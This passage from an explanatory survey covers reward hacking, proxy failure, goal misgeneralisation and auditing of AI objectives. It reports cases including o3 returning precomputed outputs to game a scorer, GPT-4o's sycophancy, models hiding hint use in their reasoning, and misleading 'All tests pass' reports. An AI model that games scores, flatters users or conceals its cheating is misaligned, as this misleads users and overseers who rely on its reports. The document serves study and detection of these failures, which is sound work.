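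Researchers have since found the same pattern elsewhere. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it in methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the data ends. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies training where a grader scores answers against a list of criteria. In one run, the researchers trained a model on medical questions and tested it on a separate set. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

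#### How much optimisation the data can support

If people compare more pairs of answers, developers can train a better reward model and optimise it further. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much further. Their model treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, much like the options in the noise calculation. If σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the chance that any given answer suits a prompt, then the improvement in average true reward is at most

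σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data support no further gain. This ceiling rises slowly because of the logarithm and the square root. If p is 1, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) supplied the preferences, and much smaller proxy models learned to predict them. The researchers used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while one based on M accounted for only 57.1%. But a formula based on log M accounted for 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(log M) in some runs with noisy preferences. The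 experiments are therefore good evidence that the peak rises slowly with more data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the permitted divergence grow with log(pM). This is less precise than it sounds, because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, and the peaks came from comparing gold scores, which ordinary developers don't have. They also haven't tested the formula on human preferences yet.

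Their model doesn't explain why true reward falls after the peak. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate of true reward given the comparisons, like the shrunken estimates for the ten actions. Maximising such an estimate further can be useless, but on average it does no harm. The falls in the experiments therefore indicate that real reward models are not the best possible estimates.

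### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Developers commonly subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely if errors are heavy-tailed. For example, if errors exceed x with probability 1/x², errors above 10,000 have a probability of one in 100 million. A model that raises that probability to one in 1,000 increases its average error, and so its average proxy score, by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.01, and true value hasn't improved. With standard normal errors, raising the average by 10 would take a KL divergence of 50.

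Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of this danger in two reward models. When they scored 16,000 answers written by a language model, the rewards were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards. A model that used the best string 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only 0.026, at a divergence of 13.35. These results are reassuring for those two models, which were small or medium-sized even by 2024 standards, but the researchers warn that rewards from other sources could have heavy-tailed errors.

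#### Reward hacking as a breakdown of correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues use a different measure of distance, based on their definition of a proxy as something that correlates with true reward under a base policy. They say *reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves lower true reward than the base policy. In Neth's terms, this is a positive actual proxy loss, with the base policy as the status quo. In their traffic simulator, cars that maximise average speed block the ramps onto the motorway, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation between speed and short commutes in ordinary traffic did not indicate the problem.

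Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the gain in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation between proxy and true reward. The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares how often each situation and action occurs under the new policy with how often it occurs under the base policy. It is the average ratio of the first frequency to the second, taken over the new policy, minus 1.

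Suppose the correlation is 0.8, proxy scores are normally distributed, and a new policy keeps only the half of ordinary behaviour with the highest scores. Everything it does is twice as common as before, so χ² is 1. The proxy rises by 0.8 standard deviations, and true reward must rise by at least (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25 standard deviations. If the policy keeps only the top tenth, χ² is 9 and the proxy rises by 1.75. Since this is less than 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. The formula is much more cautious than the noise calculation because it covers every way in which proxy and target could diverge. If the new policy does something that never happens under the base policy, there is no guarantee.

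Chi-squared divergence is also highly sensitive to behaviour that was previously very rare. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, it is about 100 where KL divergence is 0.01. The guarantee wouldn't apply there, because it requires a finite standard deviation and those errors don't have one.

Another difference is that Laidlaw and colleagues limit changes in the situations a system reaches as well as in its actions. In a diabetes treatment simulator, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A system that gives slightly less insulin each time barely changes its actions, but the patient's blood sugar can drift far outside the healthy range. The table shows true rewards in three simulators. Higher (less negative) rewards are better.

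| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Maximise the proxy freely | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Maximise the proxy with a χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Train on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the traffic and diabetes simulators, training with the penalty achieved roughly 85% of the gain that training on the true reward would have. In the pandemic simulator, where the proxy ignores the political cost of decisions, it achieved only 11%. These figures use whichever penalty strength gave the best true reward. A developer who can't measure true reward can't choose the strength this way, but the theory suggests one if they know r. To estimate r, developers need true values for a sample of ordinary behaviour, but not for the new behaviour that training might produce.

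### Several proxies, a changing proxy or a stopping rule

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a very capable AI system with a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Under the paper's conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. Designers still have to find the right limit, which depends on the target. The usual responses to proxy failure differ mainly in how much knowledge of the target they require.

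#### Using several proxies

Averaging proxies works well when their errors are independent. In the noise calculation, picking the best of 1,000 options by the average of four such proxies gives an expected value of 2.9, compared with 2.3 for a single proxy. If the four proxies share the same error, the expected value stays at 2.3. In practice the errors overlap, and Aouad and colleagues review work which found that using several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

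Neth points out that a set of proxies can still leave a feature unmeasured. If every proxy in his example depends only on x, so does any combination of them, and maximising that combination still reduces y to zero. People who use this method don't need to know how much each feature matters, but they need at least one proxy for every feature that matters.

#### Changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy as circumstances change. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as how much true value it adds per unit of cost. At each step, the proxy should include the most and least sensitive features, weighted as they are in the true value, and the system must keep all the others constant. Given compactness and some further assumptions about the shapes of value and cost, repeating this step leads to the best possible state.

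On the recommendation website, revenue and engagement start at 1, so raising them takes few resources, while diversity and well-being start at 7. The designers could first maximise revenue plus diversity with the other two features fixed. Both would move to 5, raising the total from 16 to 18. Doing the same with engagement and well-being would raise it to 20, the maximum. Each proxy includes only two of the four features, but optimising any single two-feature proxy would not have led to this maximum.

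This needs a lot of knowledge. Neth objects that people who could measure every feature and its sensitivity would hardly need a proxy. That is a good objection if they have to measure everything all the time, but a website might be able to survey its users' well-being once a year even though it can't use well-being to score every recommendation. Keeping the other features constant is harder, because a system can't easily protect features that nobody has listed.

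There is also a limit on how fast the system can change things between updates. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in the worst case, a system could greatly damage an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe decision would be to switch the system off immediately. To guarantee progress, they assume that the system sacrifices omitted features only when doing so helps the proxy, and that it moves slowly enough for people to react.

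#### Stopping when true value falls

Neth's most modest proposal is to optimise the best available proxy, stop when true value starts to fall, and look for a better proxy. To do this, people only need to know whether things are getting better or worse. In Neth's example, this would preserve a value of 6.58 from (3, 3) and 6 from (2, 2). The approach limits the damage but can't guarantee an improvement, because true value might fall from the start.

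Even the direction of change can be hard to detect. In the run on medical questions, the total decline after step 240 was about three points. If a developer had marked 100 answers right or wrong at each stage, the standard error of each score would have been about 4.6 points. Harm can also take years to appear, as when a department's neglect of difficult problems only shows once its older work goes out of date. True value may also fall for reasons unrelated to the proxy. If a department loses its funding and has a bad year, it shouldn't conclude that counting papers was the cause. Comparing it with similar departments that don't count papers would help to separate the effect of the proxy from that of the lost funding. With AI systems, people also have to be able to switch the system off. Neth thinks ensuring this is probably easier than finding an ideal proxy at every stage.

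The measure used to decide when to stop optimising can become a proxy too. If developers try hundreds of training runs and keep the one with the best gold score, they are also selecting for errors in that score. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train their language model directly on its "true" reward because they had found that, with enough optimisation, the model could hack that reward as well. Developers can guard against this by holding back a sample of human judgements, using it only once to check the final version, and collecting new judgements if they resume training.

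## Auditing the objectives that AI systems write, learn and pursue

Developers who decide how hard to optimise an objective must also check that it is the one they meant. Suppose a charity uses AI to plan routes for three vans that deliver hot meals. The organisers don't want anybody to get a cold meal. The last meal on the longest route has the most time to cool, so they ask for the longest route to be as short as possible. A language model turns this request into a formula and program code. Later the charity trains a new planning system, using drivers' ratings of past plans as the reward. The aim can change at any step between what the organisers intended and where the vans go.

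*When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (Yan and Cheng, 2026) describes a similar chain for image generators. People express what they want through prompts, choices and ratings, developers turn these into something a computer can optimise, and people should then judge the results. An auditor can check this chain one link at a time.

| Link | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|
| Intention to instruction | The organisers' verdicts on particular plans, and the verdicts their instruction implies |
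| Instruction to formal objective | The written request, the formula and the code |
| Formal objective to training signal | The plans the formula ranks highest, and the plans that earn the most reward |
| Training signal to learned goal | The system's choices in cases where goals that fit the training equally well disagree |
| Learned goal to result | The score, and what the system did to get it |

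Checking each link separately shows where a fault came in. But several small losses can each look acceptable and still add up to a large one, so somebody should also compare the final plans with the original intention. Automated scores may be unsuitable for this comparison. Yan and Cheng warn that these scores often share assumptions with the objective the developers optimised, in which case both can rise while people see no improvement.

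### Objectives that language models write

Companies use mathematical optimisation to plan deliveries, staffing and power supply. An expert states what to minimise or maximise, which quantities the planner can choose and which rules the plan must satisfy, then writes code for a solver, a program that finds the best solution. Language models can now do both steps from a description in ordinary language. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that audits what the models write and a catalogue of 83 kinds of error.

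One of these is *objective substitution*, where the model replaces the measure it should optimise with a related but non-equivalent one. Their example closely resembles the charity's. A planner wants to shorten the longest route in a fleet of refrigerated vehicles, but the code minimises the total distance. Suppose the charity has two possible plans.

| Plan | Route lengths (km) | Longest route | Total distance |
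|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Uneven | 20, 30, 80 | 80 | 130 |

The even plan is better by the charity's standard, but a program that minimises total distance picks the uneven one, in which someone's dinner travels 80 km. The program reports this plan as optimal, which is correct for total distance.

Developers usually test such programs by checking whether they find the correct optimal value for an example. This check can easily miss a substitution. If the example has only one van, the longest route is also the total distance, so both formulas give the same value. The fault appears only when the charity runs the program for all three of its vans.

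The catalogue also includes errors in which a model turns a strict rule into a penalty. Suppose no meal may spend more than an hour in a van, but the code allows longer trips at a penalty of £1 a minute. If an extra driver costs £40 and would save 30 minutes of overrun, the program will accept the £30 penalty and deliver the meals late, even though nobody at the charity agreed to relax the rule on those terms. Li and colleagues consider this kind of error among the most dangerous in industry, where the rule may concern safety.

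#### How well OptArgus finds errors

OptArgus compares the description with the formula, and the formula with the code. A coordinating program decides which of four specialist AI auditors should look at a case. They cover objectives, variables (the quantities to choose), constraints (the rules) and code. The system then merges their findings into a short report, or reports nothing. Li and colleagues compared it with a single AI auditor that had the same catalogue and did everything in one pass. They used three test sets:

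- 484 formulations that experts had confirmed were correct;
- 1,266 formulations into which the researchers had inserted exactly one error;
- 6,292 formulations that 13 language models had written for the same 484 problems, which experts then checked.

| Result | Single auditor | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct formulations on which it reported no error | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| Inserted errors whose exact type it named first | 33.9% | 40.3% |
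| F1 for any error in models' own work | 0.521 | 0.617 |
| F1 for errors in the objective | 0.404 | 0.541 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if an auditor finds most errors and most of its alarms are correct. The experts found 92 errors in the objective. An auditor that caught 50 of them and raised 43 false alarms would have an F1 of about 0.54, so OptArgus is useful for deciding what a person should read first but can't replace that person's review. Its performance also depends on the language model it uses. With a different model, the share of correct formulations that OptArgus did not flag fell to 72.7%, still above the single auditor's 60.3%.

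The usual test checks whether a formulation gives the right optimal value, but a wrong formulation can pass it. ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B found the right value for 354 of the 484 problems, but experts judged 110 of those formulations (31.1%) to be wrong. Across all 13 models, they judged about 12% of the formulations that gave the right value to be wrong, and for the best model, 1%. The test also misleads people choosing a model. SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B matched the right value most often, on 90.3% of the problems, but came only seventh by the share of formulations that were entirely correct.

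The 31.1% covers errors of every type, and probably few of them are objective substitutions. Only 92 of the 6,292 formulations had any error in the objective, while 1,126 had errors in the variables, such as allowing a fraction of a truck. The experts didn't sort the models' own errors into finer categories, so we can't calculate a rate for substitution from this study. Li and colleagues also left out the strongest commercial models because these problems were too easy for them to produce enough errors to study. We can therefore infer little from the figures about how often the best models write a wrong objective, but they do show that a correct answer is weak evidence of a correct formulation.

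The charity can check its program without OptArgus. It can enter a small problem where it knows that the even plan is better by its standard but the uneven plan is shorter overall, and see which plan the program returns.

### What the training signal rewards

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. The Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, so an auditor who read only that document would have missed the problem.

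OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the others OpenAI uses in reinforcement learning. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

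This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how adding a useful signal can have this effect. A user describes a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model can either point out the flaw or praise the plan.

| Answer | Main signal | User feedback | Reward with 20% weight on feedback | Reward with 50% weight on feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Praises the plan | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

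Praise gets a higher reward once feedback has over 37.5% of the weight. Neither signal has changed, and each may be informative on its own. An auditor who checks the signals one by one will miss the reversal, which appears only when comparing the combined rewards for a pair of answers like these.

OpenAI checked the update before release. Its automated evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users, and people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy, so managers had to weigh the testers' impression against good figures, and they decided to release the update.

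The A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed because they measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the new training signal came from the same kind of click. If training had taught the model to please users at the expense of helping them, the test results would have looked good because of it. The testers judged the answers without relying on clicks, so their doubts were more informative than their vague wording suggests. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on such judgements even when the A/B tests look good.

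This explanation comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment. The company hasn't published a comparison of versions trained with and without the feedback signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, which is compatible with the later explanation but less specific.

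This case shows all three signs of silent substitution. OpenAI still described its aim as helping users, the update favoured approval over help where they conflicted, and the company had decided to use the feedback but not to let approval replace help. Thumbs-down clicks from users who wanted honesty did not prevent the substitution.

### Goals that a system learns

A developer can write the right objective, reward exactly what it specifies, and still end up with a system that pursues something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The researchers trained an AI agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. They rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, which was at the far right in every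 training level.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. This retained skill distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from ordinary failure, in which a system does nothing sensible in unfamiliar surroundings. The difference matters for safety because a competent system with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

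A success rate can hide the problem unless the auditor also knows how often the system would succeed if it ignored the target completely. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels when the coin could be anywhere. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a player who crosses a level often runs into the coin by accident, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the standard agent was pursuing the coin. The researchers think its small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it.

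Describing what the agent does pursue also takes some care. "Go right" fits its behaviour, but so does "go to the tall wall at the end". Langosco and colleagues ran further tests to separate the two, and the results favoured "go right". Any description of a system's learned goal is a hypothesis that fits the cases people have tried and may fail on the next one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term *goal-environment ambiguity* for two goals that produce the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. More training levels of the same kind don't distinguish such goals, just as ten more years of records like plans A and B wouldn't reveal whether the department cares about research success.

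An auditor can't assume that the amount of variety in training that worked for one task will be enough for another. In the CoinRun experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept heading for the corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

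#### What training history predicts

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied whether people can predict a learned goal from how a system was trained. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned to find a single object, such as a red cross. The others learned to find one object and then trained on another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

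The agents chose between objects fairly consistently, although nothing in training had taught them to choose. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. What an agent learned to seek in the first stage still influenced it after the second, even when the two objects had no features in common. If the objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. In those cases, reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably.

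An auditor who reads only the last training objective can therefore miss part of the cause. This may matter for language models, which developers train in several stages with different objectives, but Brown and Young tested only small agents in toy mazes. Results don't always carry over even from one maze to another. Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape more than colour. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem or a red line, it followed colour, choosing the gem 89% of the time.

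#### Understanding a target without pursuing it

The CoinRun agent probably had no concept of a coin to pursue. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after the agent had made mistakes. When they looked into why, the evidence suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all.

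It is tempting to conclude that the problem will disappear as AI systems come to understand people better. A modern language model can explain perfectly well what a charity means by feeding its clients. But a system can have an accurate concept of the target without that concept determining what it does. Suppose the charity rewards its new planning system whenever clients are well fed, and it performs well for a year. Two quite different things could have gone wrong:

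1. The system pursues a single concept that is slightly off, such as clients signing for their meals. In the first year, everyone who signs also eats.
2. The system pursues several things, such as short routes, few complaints and low fuel use, and none of them is about food. With the present vans and streets, the balance between them happens to keep people fed.

The first system fails when clients start signing for meals they can't eat. The second may fail when fuel gets expensive, because this upsets the balance. Either system might correctly answer "no" when asked whether a client who signs for a meal and throws it away has been fed, but that would show only that it understands the word "fed". The auditor has to set up a choice between more signatures and more people fed. The auditor also has to vary the price of fuel, because a test for the first fault could miss the second.

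This argument shows that a model can understand a value without pursuing it, but not that this usually happens. When people give a language model a written instruction, it interprets the words with the same concepts it uses to explain them, and those concepts may well guide what it does. It doesn't have to learn what a well-fed client is from rewards alone. Auditors can test how reliably the concepts guide it when acting against them would earn a higher score.

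### Scores earned by cheating

Reward hacking offers the most direct evidence, because investigators can read what a system did to get its score. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) at a larger, more varied set. In one case, METR asked o3 for a faster version of a program. The model found the correct output that the scoring program had already calculated, and returned that instead of writing a faster program.

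A model's rate of cheating therefore depends heavily on the tasks. In the research tasks, the model could see how METR would score it, which may explain much of the difference. Both figures come from a model from early 2025 and may not hold for current models.

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

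In an invented example, a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 8 honestly, cheats on 6 and fails 6. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the testers exclude those attempts. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's time horizon under the first scoring rule, but within it under the other two.

The right choice depends on what the figure is for. An employer who wants to know how often the model will deliver finished work should count cheating as failure. None of the three choices clearly shows what the model is capable of, because a cheated task doesn't reveal whether the model could have solved it honestly. If the model mostly cheats on the hardest tasks, leaving those attempts out makes the remaining set too easy. A single published number doesn't show which choice the testers made, so they should give the range and say how often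 the model cheated.

Reward hacking can also happen without any training. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a system that was meant to identify defects. Its written instructions were revised to get better marks from an AI judge. After one revision, the share of its explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised instructions used vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. The figures come from Wahi's earlier report of a single case, so they show that this can happen but not how often. An auditor can see what has changed in a prompt by reading it, but can't understand a change to a model's parameters that way. Even so, Wahi points out that a small change in wording can have large effects on behaviour that are hard to foresee.

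### Who fails to notice the swap

A proxy can replace the intended value without the user noticing, without the model recognising it, or both. When the charity's program minimises total distance, the organisers see a list of routes labelled "optimal", with no sign that the objective has changed. Many users liked the answers they got after the sycophantic update, so the people best placed to complain had little reason to. A user who sees only a high score can make the same mistake as the head teacher who takes altered grades as evidence of learning.

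It is harder to tell whether the model recognises the swap. If the CoinRun agent has no representation of the coin, it almost certainly doesn't. But METR reports that when it questioned o3 about its cheating, the model acknowledged that this was not what the user intended. It could tell the proxy from the target and still pursued the proxy, which makes it more like the teacher who alters the grades than a referee who mistakes fame for importance.

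That comparison is limited, because an answer given after the task may not reflect what happened during it. The model may simply be judging the record of its own actions, as any reader could. One check is to show the same record to a second model that played no part in the task. If the second model gives the same verdict, the first model's answer shows only that it can recognise cheating in a transcript, not that it recognised the cheating at the time. Similarly, students who felt unsure of "10 cents" didn't necessarily know that they had answered a different question.

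Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so investigators have looked there for signs of recognition. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers then trained models in six settings that rewarded them for following hints to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the hint in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

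An auditor who counted only admissions would badly underestimate how often models cheat. If a model cheated in 100 of 1,000 attempts and admitted it in 2% of those, the auditor would find two cases and report a rate of 0.2% instead of 10%. However, following a hint in a multiple-choice question takes hardly any reasoning, whereas cheating on a long programming task may require a model to work out how the scoring program runs, which is harder to do without leaving some trace in its reasoning. The models in these experiments are also well over a year old.

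A model's reasoning can help an auditor detect cheating even when it contains no admission. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reviews results from a collection of programming tasks in which AI judges looked for cheating. At a false alarm rate of 5% on honest attempts, the judges caught 62% of the cheating when they could read the reasoning and 44% when they could see only the actions and their results. But the agents had been told to cheat, and another model had then rewritten their reasoning to remove explicit references to the cheating. The results therefore don't show how often a model that cheats unprompted will disclose it.

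The final message matters most to the user, and it may omit something that appears in the reasoning. An auditor should therefore use the model's actions to establish how often it cheated, then count separately how often it disclosed the cheating in its reasoning and in its message to the user. A user who reads "I couldn't fix the bug, so I changed the test to make it pass" can reject the work. If the message is only "All tests pass", it is true of the tests, which are the proxy, but the user will probably take it to mean that the bug is fixed.

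## Recovering the intended objective from a flawed one

When an auditor finds that the charity's program minimises total distance, the organisers can correct the formula. But often nobody has found the fault before the system has to act in conditions its designers never considered. A flawed objective still contains information about the target. For example, the organisers probably tried their formula on a few familiar routes and liked the results. Designers can therefore build a system that treats its objective, or its training examples, as evidence about what people want.

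### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a designer's reward produces good behaviour in the setting the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer expects only dirt and grass, so the reward doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes the reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

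A reward in this method is a list of weights, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of grass squares. A route's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The robot works out how probable it is that Alice's true weights are w:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w).

- ∝ means "is proportional to".
- w̃ is the list of weights that Alice wrote, and M̃ is the training environment, the setting she had in mind.
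- P(w) is how probable w was before anyone saw her reward.
- φ̃ is the average amount of each feature on the routes the robot takes in M̃ when it follows w̃. So w·φ̃ is how well those routes score if w is what Alice really wants.
- β is how good Alice is at choosing rewards. If β is 0, her choice is no evidence at all.
- Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × w·φ̃) over every reward she could have written, each with its own φ̃.

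Suppose the training map has two routes. One crosses three squares of grass, and the other stays on dirt but is two steps longer. Alice could write a reward that sends the robot along either route, and she writes one that sends it along the dirt. Before seeing her reward, we think it equally likely that she considers a square of grass as bad as an extra step or that she doesn't mind grass. If she dislikes grass, the dirt route is better by 1 point, so with β = 1 she would write this reward with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. If she doesn't mind grass, the dirt route is worse by 2 points, and the probability is 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12. The probability that she dislikes grass rises from 50% to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12) = 86%.

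We can't learn how Alice feels about lava from the same calculation, because no route on the training map crosses any. Each route's score is the same whether she hates lava or loves it, and so is Z(w). Her leaving lava out is therefore not evidence that she doesn't mind it.

This uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose a square of lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, with equal probability. The average is 0, so a robot that maximised expected reward would drive straight across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot draw a sample of possible weights and choose the route with the best worst case. Crossing two squares of lava could then lose it 20 points, so it would accept a detour of up to 19 steps. They acknowledge that the robot would also avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, if nothing like them had appeared in training.

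In one test on simulated maps, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. A reward based on either sensor explained Alice's choice equally well, so the cautious robot went to the real target, which both sensors identified. In a harder test, the robot had no lava detector and received only raw measurements of each square, but it still avoided lava better than a literal robot did. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

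*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, states that the robot must know which setting the designer had in mind and which rewards the designer could have chosen. A company that kept no record of what it tested can't supply this information. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines them as evidence about one true reward. The method treats the designer's errors as independent, so if Alice underrates damage to grass every time, five rewards with the same mistake will count as five separate pieces of evidence.

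### Finding rival readings of the same examples

A system that learns from examples faces a similar problem. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, imagine training photographs in which cows always stand on grass and camels on sand. A classifier can label all of them correctly by looking at the animal or at the ground, and ordinary training usually settles on whichever is easier to learn. Their method, DivDis, looks for both:

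1. Train a neural network with two or more outputs, called heads, each of which must classify the labelled photographs correctly.
2. At the same time, train the heads to give statistically independent answers on unlabelled photographs from the place where people will use the system.
3. Rank the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads disagree, and ask a person to label the top few.
4. Keep the head that agrees with the person most often.

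A cow in the desert should rank near the top. It is a separating case, like those the councillors had to invent by hand. In step 2, the heads should be independent rather than opposed, because a head that always gave the opposite answer would still be using the same feature.

Asking about photographs for which a single classifier has low confidence in its label would work less well. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a classifier that has learned a misleading feature can be highly confident and wrong. A classifier that identifies animals by the ground they stand on will confidently label a cow in the desert as a camel, so nobody will ask about that photograph.

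In one test, the labelled photographs showed water birds only against water and land birds only against land. The researchers measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4% with 16 labels from a person. Two separately trained networks reached 36.0% even when labels helped to choose between them, presumably because both had learned to use the background. In a related comparison, DivDis with four labels beat two methods that had 128.

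DivDis has a less clear advantage when the training data already contain some exceptions. On a set of celebrity portraits, when researchers could use group labels to tune both methods, an earlier method reached 81.1% accuracy on the worst group and DivDis reached 55.0%. When they tuned without group labels, the earlier method fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

#### How much the readings disagree

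None of this works unless the data include cases where the readings differ. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a related result for labelled data from several environments. If the misleading feature has the same relationship to the label in every environment, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the right feature. Learning gets easier once the environments differ, and in one setting doubling the difference cuts the data needed to a quarter.

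Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that the share of disagreements also matters. DivDis works best when the misleading feature is right on half of the unlabelled cases, while D-BAT, a similar method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), works best when that feature is always wrong. Under other conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best network design reduced accuracy by up to 20 points.

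Suppose half of 1,000 unlabelled photographs show cows, and only 100 show an animal on the wrong kind of ground. Two independent heads would disagree on about 500 photographs, at least 400 of them ordinary. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by letting the user set a minimum rate of disagreement, here 10%. ACE then increases the heads' disagreement only on the 100 photographs where they already disagree most.

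ACE did better than DivDis and D-BAT when the chosen minimum disagreement rate was at or slightly below the true rate. With a minimum of 50%, it did poorly on data where the readings disagreed less often. Users can look for a rate beyond which the heads fit new data noticeably worse, but Daniels and colleagues call their rule for finding that point somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that the heads may learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

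#### Concept extrapolation

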